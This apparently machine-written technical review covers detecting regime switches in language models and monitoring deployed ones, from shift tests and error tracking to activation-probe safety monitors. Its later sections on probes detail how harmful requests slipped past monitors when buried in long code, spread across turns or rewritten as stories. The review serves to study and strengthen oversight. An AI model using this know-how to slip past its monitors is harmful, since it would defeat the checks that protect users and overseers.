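Arnold and colleagues first tried a prompt with a known answer, "T is larger than 42. True or False?", replacing T with different whole numbers. The scan peaked around 42 in the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral and Llama 3, but it was flat in the base versions and in all four Pythia models they tested.

The peak confirms that the method works, but it isn't evidence of a regime switch, because the correct answer changes at 42. The flat curves don't prove that base models can't order numbers, because base models often continue a text instead of answering it, and in Cacioli's study the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 had similar number geometry. To find a silent switch, a scan needs prompts whose correct answer stays the same or changes smoothly.

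In the Pythia models, the second prompt, which was just the number, gave the peak between 2020 and 2021, where the token count changes. Llama and Mistral, whose tokenisers split numbers by rules that ignore frequency, had no peak there. Arnold and colleagues say only that the tokeniser may be the cause. This caution seems right, because the peak could also come from how rare the number is. Pythia's tokeniser gives common numbers their own tokens, so 2021 probably has two tokens because it was rare in the text used to build the tokeniser. A number that is rare in training text could produce different continuations regardless of how many tokens it has.

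This alternative is plausible because the Mistral models and the base version of Llama 3, tested in the same experiment, had a smaller peak around 2023 and 2024, near the end of their training data, although the number of tokens did not change. A scan around another number where Pythia's token count changes, far from any recent year, would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Jumps that come from the measurement

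A smooth change inside the model can also produce a sharp change in output. Language models turn internal scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. If the score for "yes" minus the score for "no" rises evenly from −3 to −1, 1 and 3, the probability of "yes" goes from 5% to 27%, 73% and 95%. The middle step is more than twice as large as the steps on either side, so a scan would peak there. A plot of the log-odds, which here equal the difference in scores, would be a straight line.

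*Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a real case, though across training steps rather than inputs. A smooth crossing of the range where softmax responds most strongly produced a jump that looked like a phase transition.

Pass-or-fail scoring has a similar effect. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves that a score with a cutoff can jump even when the underlying quantity changes by arbitrarily small steps. Counting only perfect answers also makes a gradual decline look steeper. If a model gets each of ten fields in a form right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, 90% of its forms are perfect. If that probability falls to 0.90, 35% are perfect. A tester can see whether the decline is gradual by also recording the share of correct fields.

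The opposite problem arises when a model's answers are coarser than its inputs. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) varied the intensity words in requests that a model had to convert into a number. Without further context, the model didn't distinguish between several mild words, such as "slightly", "marginally" and "somewhat", and often answered 50%. Stronger words produced a separate group of values. When the prompt stated a starting value, the answer depended mainly on that value. A sweep with one fixed prompt could therefore find a boundary between words that moves or disappears in another prompt.

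### Choosing between outputs and hidden states

Researchers can sweep a model's hidden states, sample its answers, or calculate the probabilities of its answers exactly.

| | Hidden states | Sampled answers | Exact answer probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Model weights | Text output; token probabilities make the comparison easier | Token probabilities for chosen answers |
| Cost for each input value | One run per prompt wording | Up to thousands of answers | One run per possible answer |
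| Changes it can miss | Those at other layers or tokens | Those that leave the answers alike | Those that leave the answers alike or affect answers not on the list |
| Main source of false alarms | Changes that the model never uses | Correct changes of answer, and chance | Correct changes of answer |

The methods require very different amounts of text. Cacioli needed 68 prompts to measure hidden states for the numbers from 4 to 20. At Arnold and colleagues' rate of 10,280 ten-token texts per number, a scan of 30 numbers takes about 3 million tokens. For questions with a short list of possible answers, *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* calculates the probability of every answer instead of sampling. The calculation must include every way of splitting an answer into tokens, because leaving one out gives a plausible but wrong result without any error message.

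Sweeps of outputs also work on closed models and can expose built-in switches. Dai and Fan ran their counting test on a company that resold access to models under many names. The models sold under eight Claude names gave almost identical answers, including the same mistakes at the same lengths, although the real models have boundaries ranging from 92 to 622. The company confirmed that it used one model for all eight names. The test took 210 short questions per name.

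Combining the two kinds of sweep gives stronger evidence than either alone. In six open models, Dai and Fan first located the boundary from the answers, then trained linear probes to read the count from hidden states for inputs below the boundary. Beyond the boundary, the reading from an early layer still rose with the true count, but at 30% to 50% of its slope below the boundary in five models and 6% in the sixth. At the last layer, the reading fell as the true count rose. Because the change was in slope, a scan that looked only for large steps between neighbouring inputs could have missed it.

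In three of the models, shifting the count in the middle layers moved the answer by 0.2 to 0.5 for each item added below the boundary, but by at most 0.1 beyond it. The counting boundary is therefore one of the few places where a measured internal change coincides with wrong answers. However, the probes learned their directions from shorter rows, so the readings and effects may be weaker partly because the count had moved to other directions.

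Neither kind of sweep can find a boundary along a property that it doesn't vary. A scan over numbers in short English prompts cannot reveal a switch that depends on prompt length or on Hindi text. Varying every property together soon requires too many tests, as with combinations of built-in settings. Coarse steps also leave gaps. In models that group digits in threes, a test with numbers of 6, 9 and 12 digits would skip every length that leaves an incomplete group.

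## Watching live traffic for changes between regimes

Users' requests vary in every way at once, so an operator can also look in live traffic for problems that sweeps miss. Most tools for this detect distribution shift, a change in the inputs that arrive, but a regime switch is a fixed property of the model. A model that encodes two-digit and three-digit numbers differently does so whether or not anyone sends it a three-digit number. A shift detector can react to that boundary only if the share of requests on each side changes. If 2% of requests have always come from a regime where the model does badly, there is no shift to detect.

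Monitoring deployed models is also a young field. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, lists detecting drift among the unsolved problems and calls validated methods "nascent". The report draws on three workshops and a review of 87 papers.

### Types of distribution shift

Statisticians classify shifts by what happens to the inputs and their correct answers. In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but each input keeps its correct answer, as when more users write in Hindi. In a label shift, the mix of correct answers changes, but the inputs that go with each answer look the same. A safety classifier, which labels requests as safe or unsafe, would face a label shift if unsafe requests became more common but stayed the same in kind. In a concept shift, the same input gets a new correct answer,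 for example because a law changes a tax rate.

An update to the model can raise the error rate even though the inputs and the correct answers stay the same, so an operator has to watch for updates too.

### How an average hides a regime

The overall error rate *E* is the sum, over all regimes, of each regime's share of traffic *w* times its error rate *e*:

*E* = Σ *wᵣeᵣ*

Suppose regime A receives 98% of requests and the model answers 95% of them correctly, while regime B receives 2% and the model answers 60% correctly. Overall accuracy is 0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 60% = 94.3%. If accuracy in B then falls to 40%, overall accuracy drops only to 93.9%.

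To detect a fall in accuracy from *p₁* to *p₂* by comparing two periods, an operator needs about this many labelled requests from each period:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] ÷ (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real fall at 80%. *n* is about 54,000 for the overall figures and about 94 within B. The operator still has to wait for about 4,700 requests to collect 94 from B, but only those 94 need labels.

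This reduction in labels depends on how closely the operator's category for B matches the actual boundary. If the category also includes four requests from A for every one from B, accuracy in that category falls only from 88% to 84%, and *n* rises to about 1,200. Locating boundaries with sweeps beforehand therefore reduces the number of labels that monitoring needs. The reduction also depends on how far accuracy falls. Detecting a fall from 60% to 55% within B takes about 1,500 labels per period.

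Overall error can also rise when no regime gets worse. If B's share grows from 2% to 10%, overall accuracy falls to 91.5%. When shares and error rates both change, the total change splits into two parts:

Σ (*w′ᵣ* − *wᵣ*)*eᵣ* + Σ *w′ᵣ*(*e′ᵣ* − *eᵣ*)

where the primes mark the new values. If B's share grows to 10% and its error rate rises from 40% to 60%, overall error rises by 4.8 points, of which 2.8 come from the new mix and 2.0 from worse answers within B. The two parts call for different repairs, so it helps to know which signals respond to which event:

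| Event | Distribution of input text | Overall accuracy | Accuracy within B | Answers to fixed test prompts from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; B has always been at 60% | Steady | Steady at 94.3% | Steady at 60% | Steady |
| B's share grows to 10% | Changes | Falls to 91.5% | Steady at 60% | Steady |
| Correct answers in B change | Steady | Falls to 93.9% | Falls to 40% | Steady |
| A model update harms B | Steady | Falls to 93.9% | Falls to 40% | Change |

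In the top row, a change alarm will never go off, so only checking the level of accuracy in B will reveal the problem.

### Comparing recent requests with a reference

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could come from the same distribution. For monitoring, one set is a reference from a period when the system worked well, and the other is a window of recent requests. The operator first turns each request into a single score or a list of numbers, such as a hidden state.

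For single scores, a common choice is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test. Let *F(x)* be the share of scores at or below *x*. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

*D* = max over *x* of |*F*_recent(*x*) − *F*_reference(*x*)|

If 80% of reference scores but only 55% of recent ones are at or below 0.2, *D* is at least 0.25.

For lists of numbers, many monitors use the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It relies on a kernel *k*, a function that measures how similar two points are, often exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖²/2*σ*²). This is 1 for identical points and approaches 0 for distant ones. The usual estimate is

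MMD² = average *k*(*x*, *x′*) + average *k*(*y*, *y′*) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*)

where *x* and *x′* are different reference requests, and *y* and *y′* are different recent ones. Suppose that pairs of reference requests have an average similarity of 0.8, pairs of recent requests 0.7, and mixed pairs 0.5. Then MMD² is 0.8 + 0.7 − 1.0 = 0.5. To find out whether that is more than chance, the operator pools the requests, splits them at random many times and recalculates MMD² each time. The real value should exceed at least 95% of the random ones.

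Both measures have a simple form when only the mix of two regimes changes. If B's share moves from *w* to *w′*, then

*D* = |*w′* − *w*| × *D* between A and B

MMD² = (*w′* − *w*)² × MMD² between A and B

If the rare regime's share of traffic stays the same, *D* and MMD² are both zero, no matter how differently the model treats the two regimes. If the share grows from 2% to 10%, *D* is at most 0.08, and MMD² is 0.64% of its value between the two regimes. Small changes in a rare regime's share are therefore hard to detect, even when its hidden states are far from the rest.

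In one experiment in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) used KS alarm thresholds of 0.187 and 0.292, depending on the size of the reference. By the formula, even if the two regimes' scores did not overlap, one regime's share of traffic would have to change by about 19 to 29 percentage points to reach those thresholds on average. This fits Leong's separate simulation, in which a KS monitor with a window of 100 detected 80% of shifts only once about 20% of the stream came from the new distribution.

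### Outputs or hidden states

In *Failing Loudly*, an influential comparison of these tests, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) used image classifiers. They altered the test set, for example by rotating images or removing most of one class, and tried several ways to summarise each image before testing. The best method overall was to run a KS test on each of the classifier's output probabilities, with a stricter threshold to allow for the number of tests. With 100 new images, this detected 64% of the shifts that affected every image but only 25% of those that affected a tenth of the images. With 1,000 images, the figures were 84% and 54%.

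That result is less encouraging for silent switches, because a test on outputs cannot detect a change in the mix of regimes if the model's outputs have the same distribution in both. A test on hidden states can detect the change if the operator picks the right tokens. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a monitor for language models that choose between options, averages the final-layer hidden states over the text that describes the situation. It leaves out the options, so rewriting them does not look like a change in the situation. The monitor then measures the distance from this average to its nearest neighbours in a reference pool. It also tracks how much probability the model gives to valid option labels, which would fall if the model started to answer in another format.

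Leong tested Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) monitors on four safety classifiers, two of them language models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, such as paraphrased harmful requests, known jailbreaks or text that mixed languages. In 694 of 800 runs, the monitor raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream with no change. With a window of 100, the alarm came about 40 prompts after the change on average.

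Detection was slowest for mixed-language text in Llama Guard 3, where it took about 94 prompts, compared with 32 in a small classifier based on DeBERTa. Llama Guard's scores may hardly respond to surface changes in language, though Leong did not test this explanation. That would be good for the classifier but would make its scores a poor signal of a language boundary. An MMD test on the classifiers' internal representations detected all 120 shifts it was given, as soon as its window of 100 was full.

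These detection rates probably overstate how well the monitors work. All the earlier prompts were harmless and most of the new ones were harmful, so the classifiers' scores should change a great deal. A switch from short harmless prompts to long harmless ones would be a fairer test of regime monitoring.

### Checking after every request

Repeated checks multiply false alarms, just as a search over many candidate boundaries does, so monitors that check continuously need a different rule.

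A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations until they become convincing. Let *z* be the latest measurement, expressed in standard deviations from its normal average. The chart updates a running total *S*:

*S* = max(0, previous *S* + *z* − *k*)

The allowance *k* stops ordinary variation from building up in the total. With *k* = 0.5 and measurements of 0.3, −0.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.2 and 1.9, the total goes 0, 0, 0.9, 2.0, 2.7, 4.1. An alarm set at 4 would go off at the sixth measurement, although no measurement was above 2.

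This makes CUSUM suitable for a slow or slight change in a regime's share. In Leong's simulation, it detected contamination of only 4% after about 930 prompts. At 12%, it took 88 prompts, while the KS monitor took 1,421 and detected only 55% of the shifts. But the simulation drew its scores from an idealised curve. On real harmless traffic from several sources, one run of CUSUM raised false alarms nearly every time and another behaved normally, and Leong could not reconcile the two results.

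Conformal martingales offer a firmer guarantee. A formula first gives each request a strangeness score, such as the model's error on it. The request's conformal p-value is roughly the share of scores, among the reference requests and itself, that are at least as high. If nothing has changed, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that they are not. After each p-value *p*, the gambler's money is multiplied by

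1 + *ε*(*p* − 0.5)

where the gambler sets *ε* to −1, 0 or 1 before seeing *p*. With *ε* = −1, a *p* of 0.02 multiplies the money by 1.48, and a *p* of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. When nothing has changed, the average factor is 1, so the gambler has no way to win on average. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the money ever reaches *c* units to at most 1/*c*. An alarm at 100 units therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever being false, however often the operator checks. Twelve p-values of 0.02 in a row would set it off.

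The guarantee requires the requests to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information as long as nothing has changed. Live traffic often breaks this condition, for instance when office workers write in the morning and students write at night.

Strict control of false alarms can also slow detection. A martingale that Leong tested raised false alarms in at most 1% of streams, compared with 2% to 9.5% for the KS monitor. But when the new prompts made up 30% of Llama Guard's stream, the martingale detected 57% of the shifts, while the KS monitor detected all of them.

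### Alarms about harmless shifts

Traffic often changes without doing harm. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one range of angles and tested it on another. Their tests correctly detected a shift, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new angles. They even found a shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, because of small differences in how people wrote the 6s.

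A better reference can prevent some false alarms. Leong's KS monitor raised false alarms on 4.3% of streams when the harmless prompts came from one dataset, and on 23.4% when they came from five, including code and creative writing. Setting the threshold on a representative mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%.

Another approach is to adjust for the new mix of inputs. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) weights each reference example by how much more or less common inputs like it have become. If B's share grows from 2% to 10%, examples from B get five times their old weight. The p-values then show whether a case is unusual given the new mix. In a test on medical spending data, a harmless change in the mix triggered an alarm from an ordinary martingale, even though it made predictions slightly safer. The weighted martingale adapted to the change and raised no alarm.

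The method runs a second martingale on the inputs alone to help diagnose the cause of an alarm. If both martingales raise an alarm, the inputs have probably moved too far for the weights to correct. If only the weighted martingale does, the correct answers have probably changed.

The adjustment can hide the growth of a regime. If B's share grows to 10% and the weights adapt perfectly, the weighted martingale should not raise an alarm, even though overall error has risen from 5.7% to 8.5%. WATCH compensates by widening the range of answers it presents as plausible, but most language models give a single answer with no such range. An operator would therefore also have to treat a signal from the input martingale as a warning.

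When the correct answers changed in the medical data, WATCH raised an alarm after about 115 cases, while a method that tracked errors directly took 475 to 537. Both had to keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 1%. Under a looser rule, which allows one false alarm per 20,000 cases on average, the gap shrank to 102 cases against 111. All these tests used small networks on tables and images, and they assumed that the correct answer to each case arrived immediately.

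### Whether more shift means more error

If larger shifts reliably caused more errors, an operator could at least rank alarms by size. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, looked for this link in WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with OpenAI's models. They trained three open models on prompts from one period, user group or region, and tested them on prompts from another. They also trained a second copy of each model on data from the same period, group or region as the test prompts, and GPT-4o picked the better of the two copies' answers. They measured how similar the two sets of prompts were with MAUVE, which is close to 1 for matching collections of text and close to 0 for very different ones.

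| What differs between training and test prompts | Similarity (MAUVE) | How often the model lost to the copy trained for the target |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 0.96 | Not tested |
| Time | 0.54 | 44% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% |

Prompts differed less between user groups than between time periods, but models lost to specialised copies about twice as often in the user-group comparison. So the size of a shift does not show which kind of shift does more harm. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the copy trained for a later month also used data from earlier months, which made the two models more alike. Losing to a specialised copy also doesn't mean that a model's answers were wrong. In the time comparison, prompts became less similar and losses rose as the gap grew, so size may be more informative when comparing shifts of the same kind.

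### Tracking errors with few labels

The direct alternative is to monitor errors. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes a standard rule, which raises an alarm when a cautious lower estimate of the average error since launch exceeds the original error by more than a set tolerance. This rule ignores harmless shifts, but measuring the error requires knowing the correct answers, which may arrive weeks later or never.

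Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, fill the gap with labels from another model, and use a few true labels to correct that model's bias. In its simplest form, the estimate is

error by model labels on unlabelled requests + (true error − error by model labels) on labelled requests

Suppose a judge model marks 8% of 1,500 unlabelled answers as wrong. On 100 answers that people also checked, the judge marks 7% as wrong and the people mark 10%. Adding this 3-point difference to the 8% gives an estimated error rate of 11%. This correction removes the judge's bias on average, even if the judge is poor, but a poor judge makes the estimate noisier.

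One test used a small language model that answered exam-style questions, with one question with a true label and 15 without at each step. Harder questions began to arrive at step 200, and the average error passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for true labels alone. With GPT-4.1 as the judge and a tuned weight on its labels, the alarm came at about step 450. The gain is modest, and the default settings allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm.

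Part of the delay comes from averaging over the whole history. Suppose the error rate jumps from 10% to 30% and the tolerance is 5 points. After 300 steps at 10%, the average takes another 100 steps to pass 15%. After 30,000 steps at 10%, it takes another 10,000. Restarting the average regularly avoids this, but each restart needs its own allowance for false alarms.

A correction for all traffic can also be wrong for one regime. If the judge misses many errors in Hindi but human reviewers check mostly English answers, the overall error rate estimate may be accurate while the estimate for Hindi is far too low. Each regime therefore needs some true labels.

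### Many regimes, many tests

Splitting traffic by language, format, prompt length and digit count can produce dozens of groups, and testing each one adds another chance of a false alarm. The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted 5% chance of a false alarm among the tests. With 20 regimes, each test gets 0.25%, and the 1.96 in the sample-size formula becomes 3.02. Detecting a fall from 60% to 40% then takes about 180 labels per period instead of 94. All 20 regimes together need about 3,600 labels per period, far fewer than the 54,000 needed for the overall average.

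For continuous monitoring, the review *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) describes a less strict standard. The operator limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false, rather than trying to prevent every false alarm. This suits a team that can investigate each alarm with little effort and would rather check a few healthy regimes than miss a damaged one.

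An operator can also test all groups at once. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for whether any group above a minimum size has lost more than a tolerable amount of accuracy. Its motivating example is a model with 85% accuracy in one hospital and 83% in another, where the small overall gap could hide serious harm to some patients. The user sets the minimum size and the tolerance in advance, so that trivial changes do not cause alarm fatigue. The test compares average errors within each group, so a group's small share of traffic does not dilute its loss as it would in MMD. The method tests separately for losses caused by a new mix of inputs and losses caused by a changed relation between inputs and answers. But it was designed for data with a fixed set of variables, so to use it on language-model traffic, someone would first have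 to record properties such as language and length for each request.

Very rare regimes remain a problem under any of these rules. If a regime accounts for one request in 100,000, collecting 94 examples would take 9.4 million requests, so writing test prompts for it is more practical than waiting.

### Fixed prompts for changes in the model

Fixed test prompts can also reveal an update to the model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) sends the same prompts repeatedly and compares the probabilities of the answer's first token. The method could detect a single extra training step, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. It found dozens of unexplained changes across hundreds of public services.

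When a service returns only text, *Model Equality Testing* (2024) applies MMD to the answers, with a kernel based on how many tokens match position by position. This is less sensitive, and *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the test detected compressed versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time. Two copies of the same model on different serving software could also look different, so an alarm does not prove that anyone replaced the model.

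Someone with access to both the old and the new version can compare their behaviour. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) gives both versions the same prompts, scores the answers for a property such as toxicity, and bets on a difference in the same way as a conformal martingale. The test lets the user set how large a difference to tolerate. Running it separately on prompts from each regime would show whether an update made responses to Hindi or long prompts worse without affecting responses to short English ones.

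Fixed test prompts can detect a change only if they reach the part of the system that has changed. In his notes on Anthropic's 2025 incident, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the company's admission that its evaluations did not capture the decline users were reporting. Claude was running on three kinds of hardware, each with its own optimisations, and privacy rules made it harder for staff to examine the bad answers. When the routing error affected 0.8% of requests, there was a 45% chance that 100 test prompts sent through the same routing would all miss the faulty servers. Sending the prompts directly to each type of server would have removed that risk.

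## Activation monitors and the boundaries at which they fail

An activation monitor checks every request as it arrives by running a probe on the deployed model's hidden states, whereas fixed test prompts check the model at intervals. The model computes those states anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. Refusal margins and the probes that partly predicted changes of answer between formats could serve as such monitors. But a probe is trained on examples from particular regimes, so the monitor can fail across a boundary even where the model itself performs well on both sides.

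### How a boundary can break a probe

A linear probe gives a hidden state *h* the score *w·h + b*, and the monitor raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold *τ*.

In the simplest failure, crossing the boundary adds the same vector *δ* to every hidden state, which changes every score by *w·δ*. Harmful requests still outrank harmless ones, but the threshold is now in the wrong place. In an invented example, a monitor's scores have a standard deviation of 1 and centre on 0 for harmless requests and 3 for harmful ones. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless requests and 75% of harmful ones. If the boundary lowers every score by 0.5, the monitor catches only 57% of harmful requests. If it raises every score by 0.5, false alarms rise to 3.4%. Using a separate threshold for each regime fixes this. An operator who only wants to hold the false-alarm rate steady can set each threshold from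 harmless requests alone.

A boundary can also rotate the direction along which harmful and harmless requests differ. If the new direction is at an angle *θ* to *w*, the gap between the two groups along *w* shrinks from 3 to 3 cos *θ*. With equal noise in all directions, the AUROC falls from 0.98 to 0.86 at 60 degrees and to 0.5 at 90 degrees, and changing the threshold cannot restore it.

Training the probe on both sides of the boundary often repairs it. If harm lies along one direction in English and a perpendicular one in Hindi, a probe that points midway between them keeps a gap of 2.12 in both languages, for an AUROC of 0.93. Yuchi and colleagues' number probes improved in much the same way when trained on both notations. The repair fails if the second regime reverses the direction, because no single *w* can then classify inputs from both regimes correctly along it. That may be why extra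 training examples did not help on "opposite day" in Lampinen and colleagues' study. The operator would then need a separate probe for each regime and a way to tell which regime applies.

A monitor that pools token scores, meaning it combines them into one score for the prompt, can fail even when the hidden states don't change. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that score +5 each, and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is +2. If 900,000 tokens of program code surround the same request, the average is −0.999, almost the same as for code alone. The fix is to pool the scores by a method other than averaging.

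A small labelled sample from beyond the boundary helps distinguish these failures. If the AUROC on this sample is still high but the error rates at the old threshold have changed, the scores have shifted. If the AUROC has dropped, the operator can score only the harmful passage, token by token. High scores on that passage suggest that pooling caused the drop, while low scores suggest that the hidden states have changed.

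### From short prompts to long ones in Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026), from Google DeepMind, gives the most detailed account of a monitor failing at a boundary. The researchers trained probes on hidden states from a layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They used about 3,200 training prompts, nearly all short and single-turn, and also chose each probe's threshold on short prompts. The long test prompts were mostly code, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

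For a prompt of *n* tokens, the simplest probe averages the token scores:

mean = (1/*n*) Σ (*w·hⱼ*)

where *hⱼ* is the hidden state of token *j*, and the constant *b* comes in afterwards. An attention probe first passes each hidden state through a small neural network, which gives *yⱼ*, and then takes a weighted average:

attention = Σ exp(*q·yⱼ*)(*v·yⱼ*) ÷ Σ exp(*q·yⱼ*)

The probe learns *v*, which scores each token, and *q*, which decides how much each token counts. MultiMax, one of the study's new designs, keeps only the highest score:

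MultiMax = max over *j* of (*v·yⱼ*)

The attention and MultiMax probes have several heads, each with its own learned vectors, and add up the heads' results.

Attention weights prevent dilution only up to a point. If each harmful token in the invented example gets 150 times the weight of an ordinary one, the harmful tokens have 99% of the total weight in the 200-token prompt but less than 2% among 900,000 tokens of code. Training a probe on short prompts doesn't push it to learn a larger ratio, because 150 is already enough there.

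MultiMax has the opposite weakness, because every extra token is another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, a 200-token prompt triggers a false alarm 0.02% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt does so 59% of the time.

The study's "rolling" probe is a compromise that calculates the attention-weighted average within every window of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest result. Distant code can't dilute a harmful passage's score, and a single stray token usually has less influence than under MultiMax. An earlier design takes the peak of a moving average of linear scores, in which each new token has half the weight.

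| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, peak of moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Trained with attention, used with MultiMax | 8.4% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 44.0% |
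| MultiMax in training and use | 15.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.8% |
| Rolling | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The mean and attention probes appear to work well on short prompts but miss most long attacks. Kramár and colleagues say in one passage that attention pooling triggers too often on long prompts, but in their results the attention probe flagged no harmless long prompts and missed nearly nine in ten attacks.

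This failure barely shows in the study's summary score, a weighted average of all its error rates in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count ten times as much as missed attacks. The attention probe has a weighted error of 3.53% and the rolling probe 2.64%. The attention probe even does slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller language model used as a classifier, which has a weighted error of 3.71%.

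Training on long prompts fixed the attention probe but took 22 times the resources, because the hidden states of prompts with up to a million tokens do not fit in the processors' memory. The rolling probe did nearly as well without any long training prompts, as did a probe designed by AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. Kramár and colleagues count the AlphaEvolve probe among those trained only on short prompts, but AlphaEvolve's scoring included errors on long prompts, so the probe's design partly drew on them.

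### A change in hidden states or a failure of pooling

Most of the evidence points to pooling as the cause of these results. They could instead come from a regime switch inside Gemini, with the model encoding harmful requests differently in long prompts.

The linear probe with a moving average learns its weights the same way as the mean probe, from short prompts alone. Changing only the pooling cut the share of long attacks missed from 99.1% to 1.7%. False alarms rose, but the probe still separates the two groups clearly, flagging 98% of attacks and 14% of harmless prompts. A direction learned from short prompts therefore still works on long ones, which rules out a large rotation.

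The placement of the attacks provides a second argument. Kramár and colleagues put the harmful request at the start of the code, at the end, or just before the last block of code. If Gemini uses causal masking, a request at the start has the same hidden states as it would in a short prompt, unless the software changes the position encoding with length, as it does for Phi-3. Pooling is then enough to explain why the mean probe missed attacks at the start, although it caught 86% of short attacks. If a third of the attacks came at the start, the probe missed at least 97% of that third.

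A smaller change in the hidden states remains possible. Under MultiMax, long prompts could produce extra false alarms because scores rise generally or because there are more tokens, and the published error rates cannot distinguish these causes. Placing the same request at the start and at the end of the same code and comparing its scores would distinguish them. A lower score at the end would mean that the preceding text had changed the request's encoding.

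The study also applied one threshold to prompts of every length. A higher threshold for long prompts would have reduced MultiMax's false alarms, though it is unclear how many attacks the probe would then have missed.

### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

A cascade combines a cheap monitor with an expensive one. The cascade in the Gemini study uses the probe's classification when its score is below a lower threshold or above an upper one, and sends everything in between to a language model. The best combination of the rolling probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than either had alone, although the error bars are wide. Kramár and colleagues report that 8% of prompts were sent to the language model in one place and about 3% in another. They also found that a cascade could beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost.

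Cascades help most when the probe's errors have middling scores, but errors at a boundary can have extreme scores. In the invented example, the long attack has an average of −0.999, so the mean probe would confidently classify it as harmless and it would not be sent to the language model. An operator who knows where the boundary is can send every prompt beyond it to the language model. Otherwise, the operator can send a random sample of the probe's confident verdicts for review.

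The language model may also fail at a boundary. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 11.4% of short attacks and 55.4% of long ones, so using it as the second stage would be a poor remedy for failures on long prompts.

### What better pooling did not solve

Changes other than length still caused many errors in the Gemini study. One test used multi-turn attacks, which began innocently and became malicious over several messages. In another, a language model rewrote each attack as part of a story.

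| Classifier | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn security chats flagged | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 63.3% | 8.2% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear, peak of moving average | 5.4% | 75.4% | 3.0% | 14.2% |
| Attention | 35.9% | 3.3% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Rolling | 26.3% | 11.5% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 13.5% | 19.7% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

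No classifier did best in every setting. The moving average caught most multi-turn attacks but also flagged three quarters of the harmless conversations about security. The rolling probe did only slightly better than the attention probe on rewritten attacks, so its advantage seems specific to length. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

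The ranking of the best probes is also uncertain. The researchers trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data. When they simulated repeating this process, the rolling probe beat AlphaEvolve's only 51% of the time.

### Probes that carry over to new data

Other monitors have performed better when the data changed. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the hidden states of Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote all the training examples, but the average AUROC was still above 0.91 on six outside datasets, which included real medical notes and red-teaming prompts.

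That figure is a limited guide to how a deployed monitor would perform, because an AUROC depends only on how cases rank within one dataset. Suppose harmless requests score between 0 and 1 in one dataset and risky ones between 2 and 3, and every score in a second dataset is 3 points higher. The AUROC is perfect in both, but a threshold of 1.5, which works in the first dataset, flags every request in the second. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%. The datasets also left out cases that GPT-4o had rated as ambiguous, which probably made the task easier than real monitoring.

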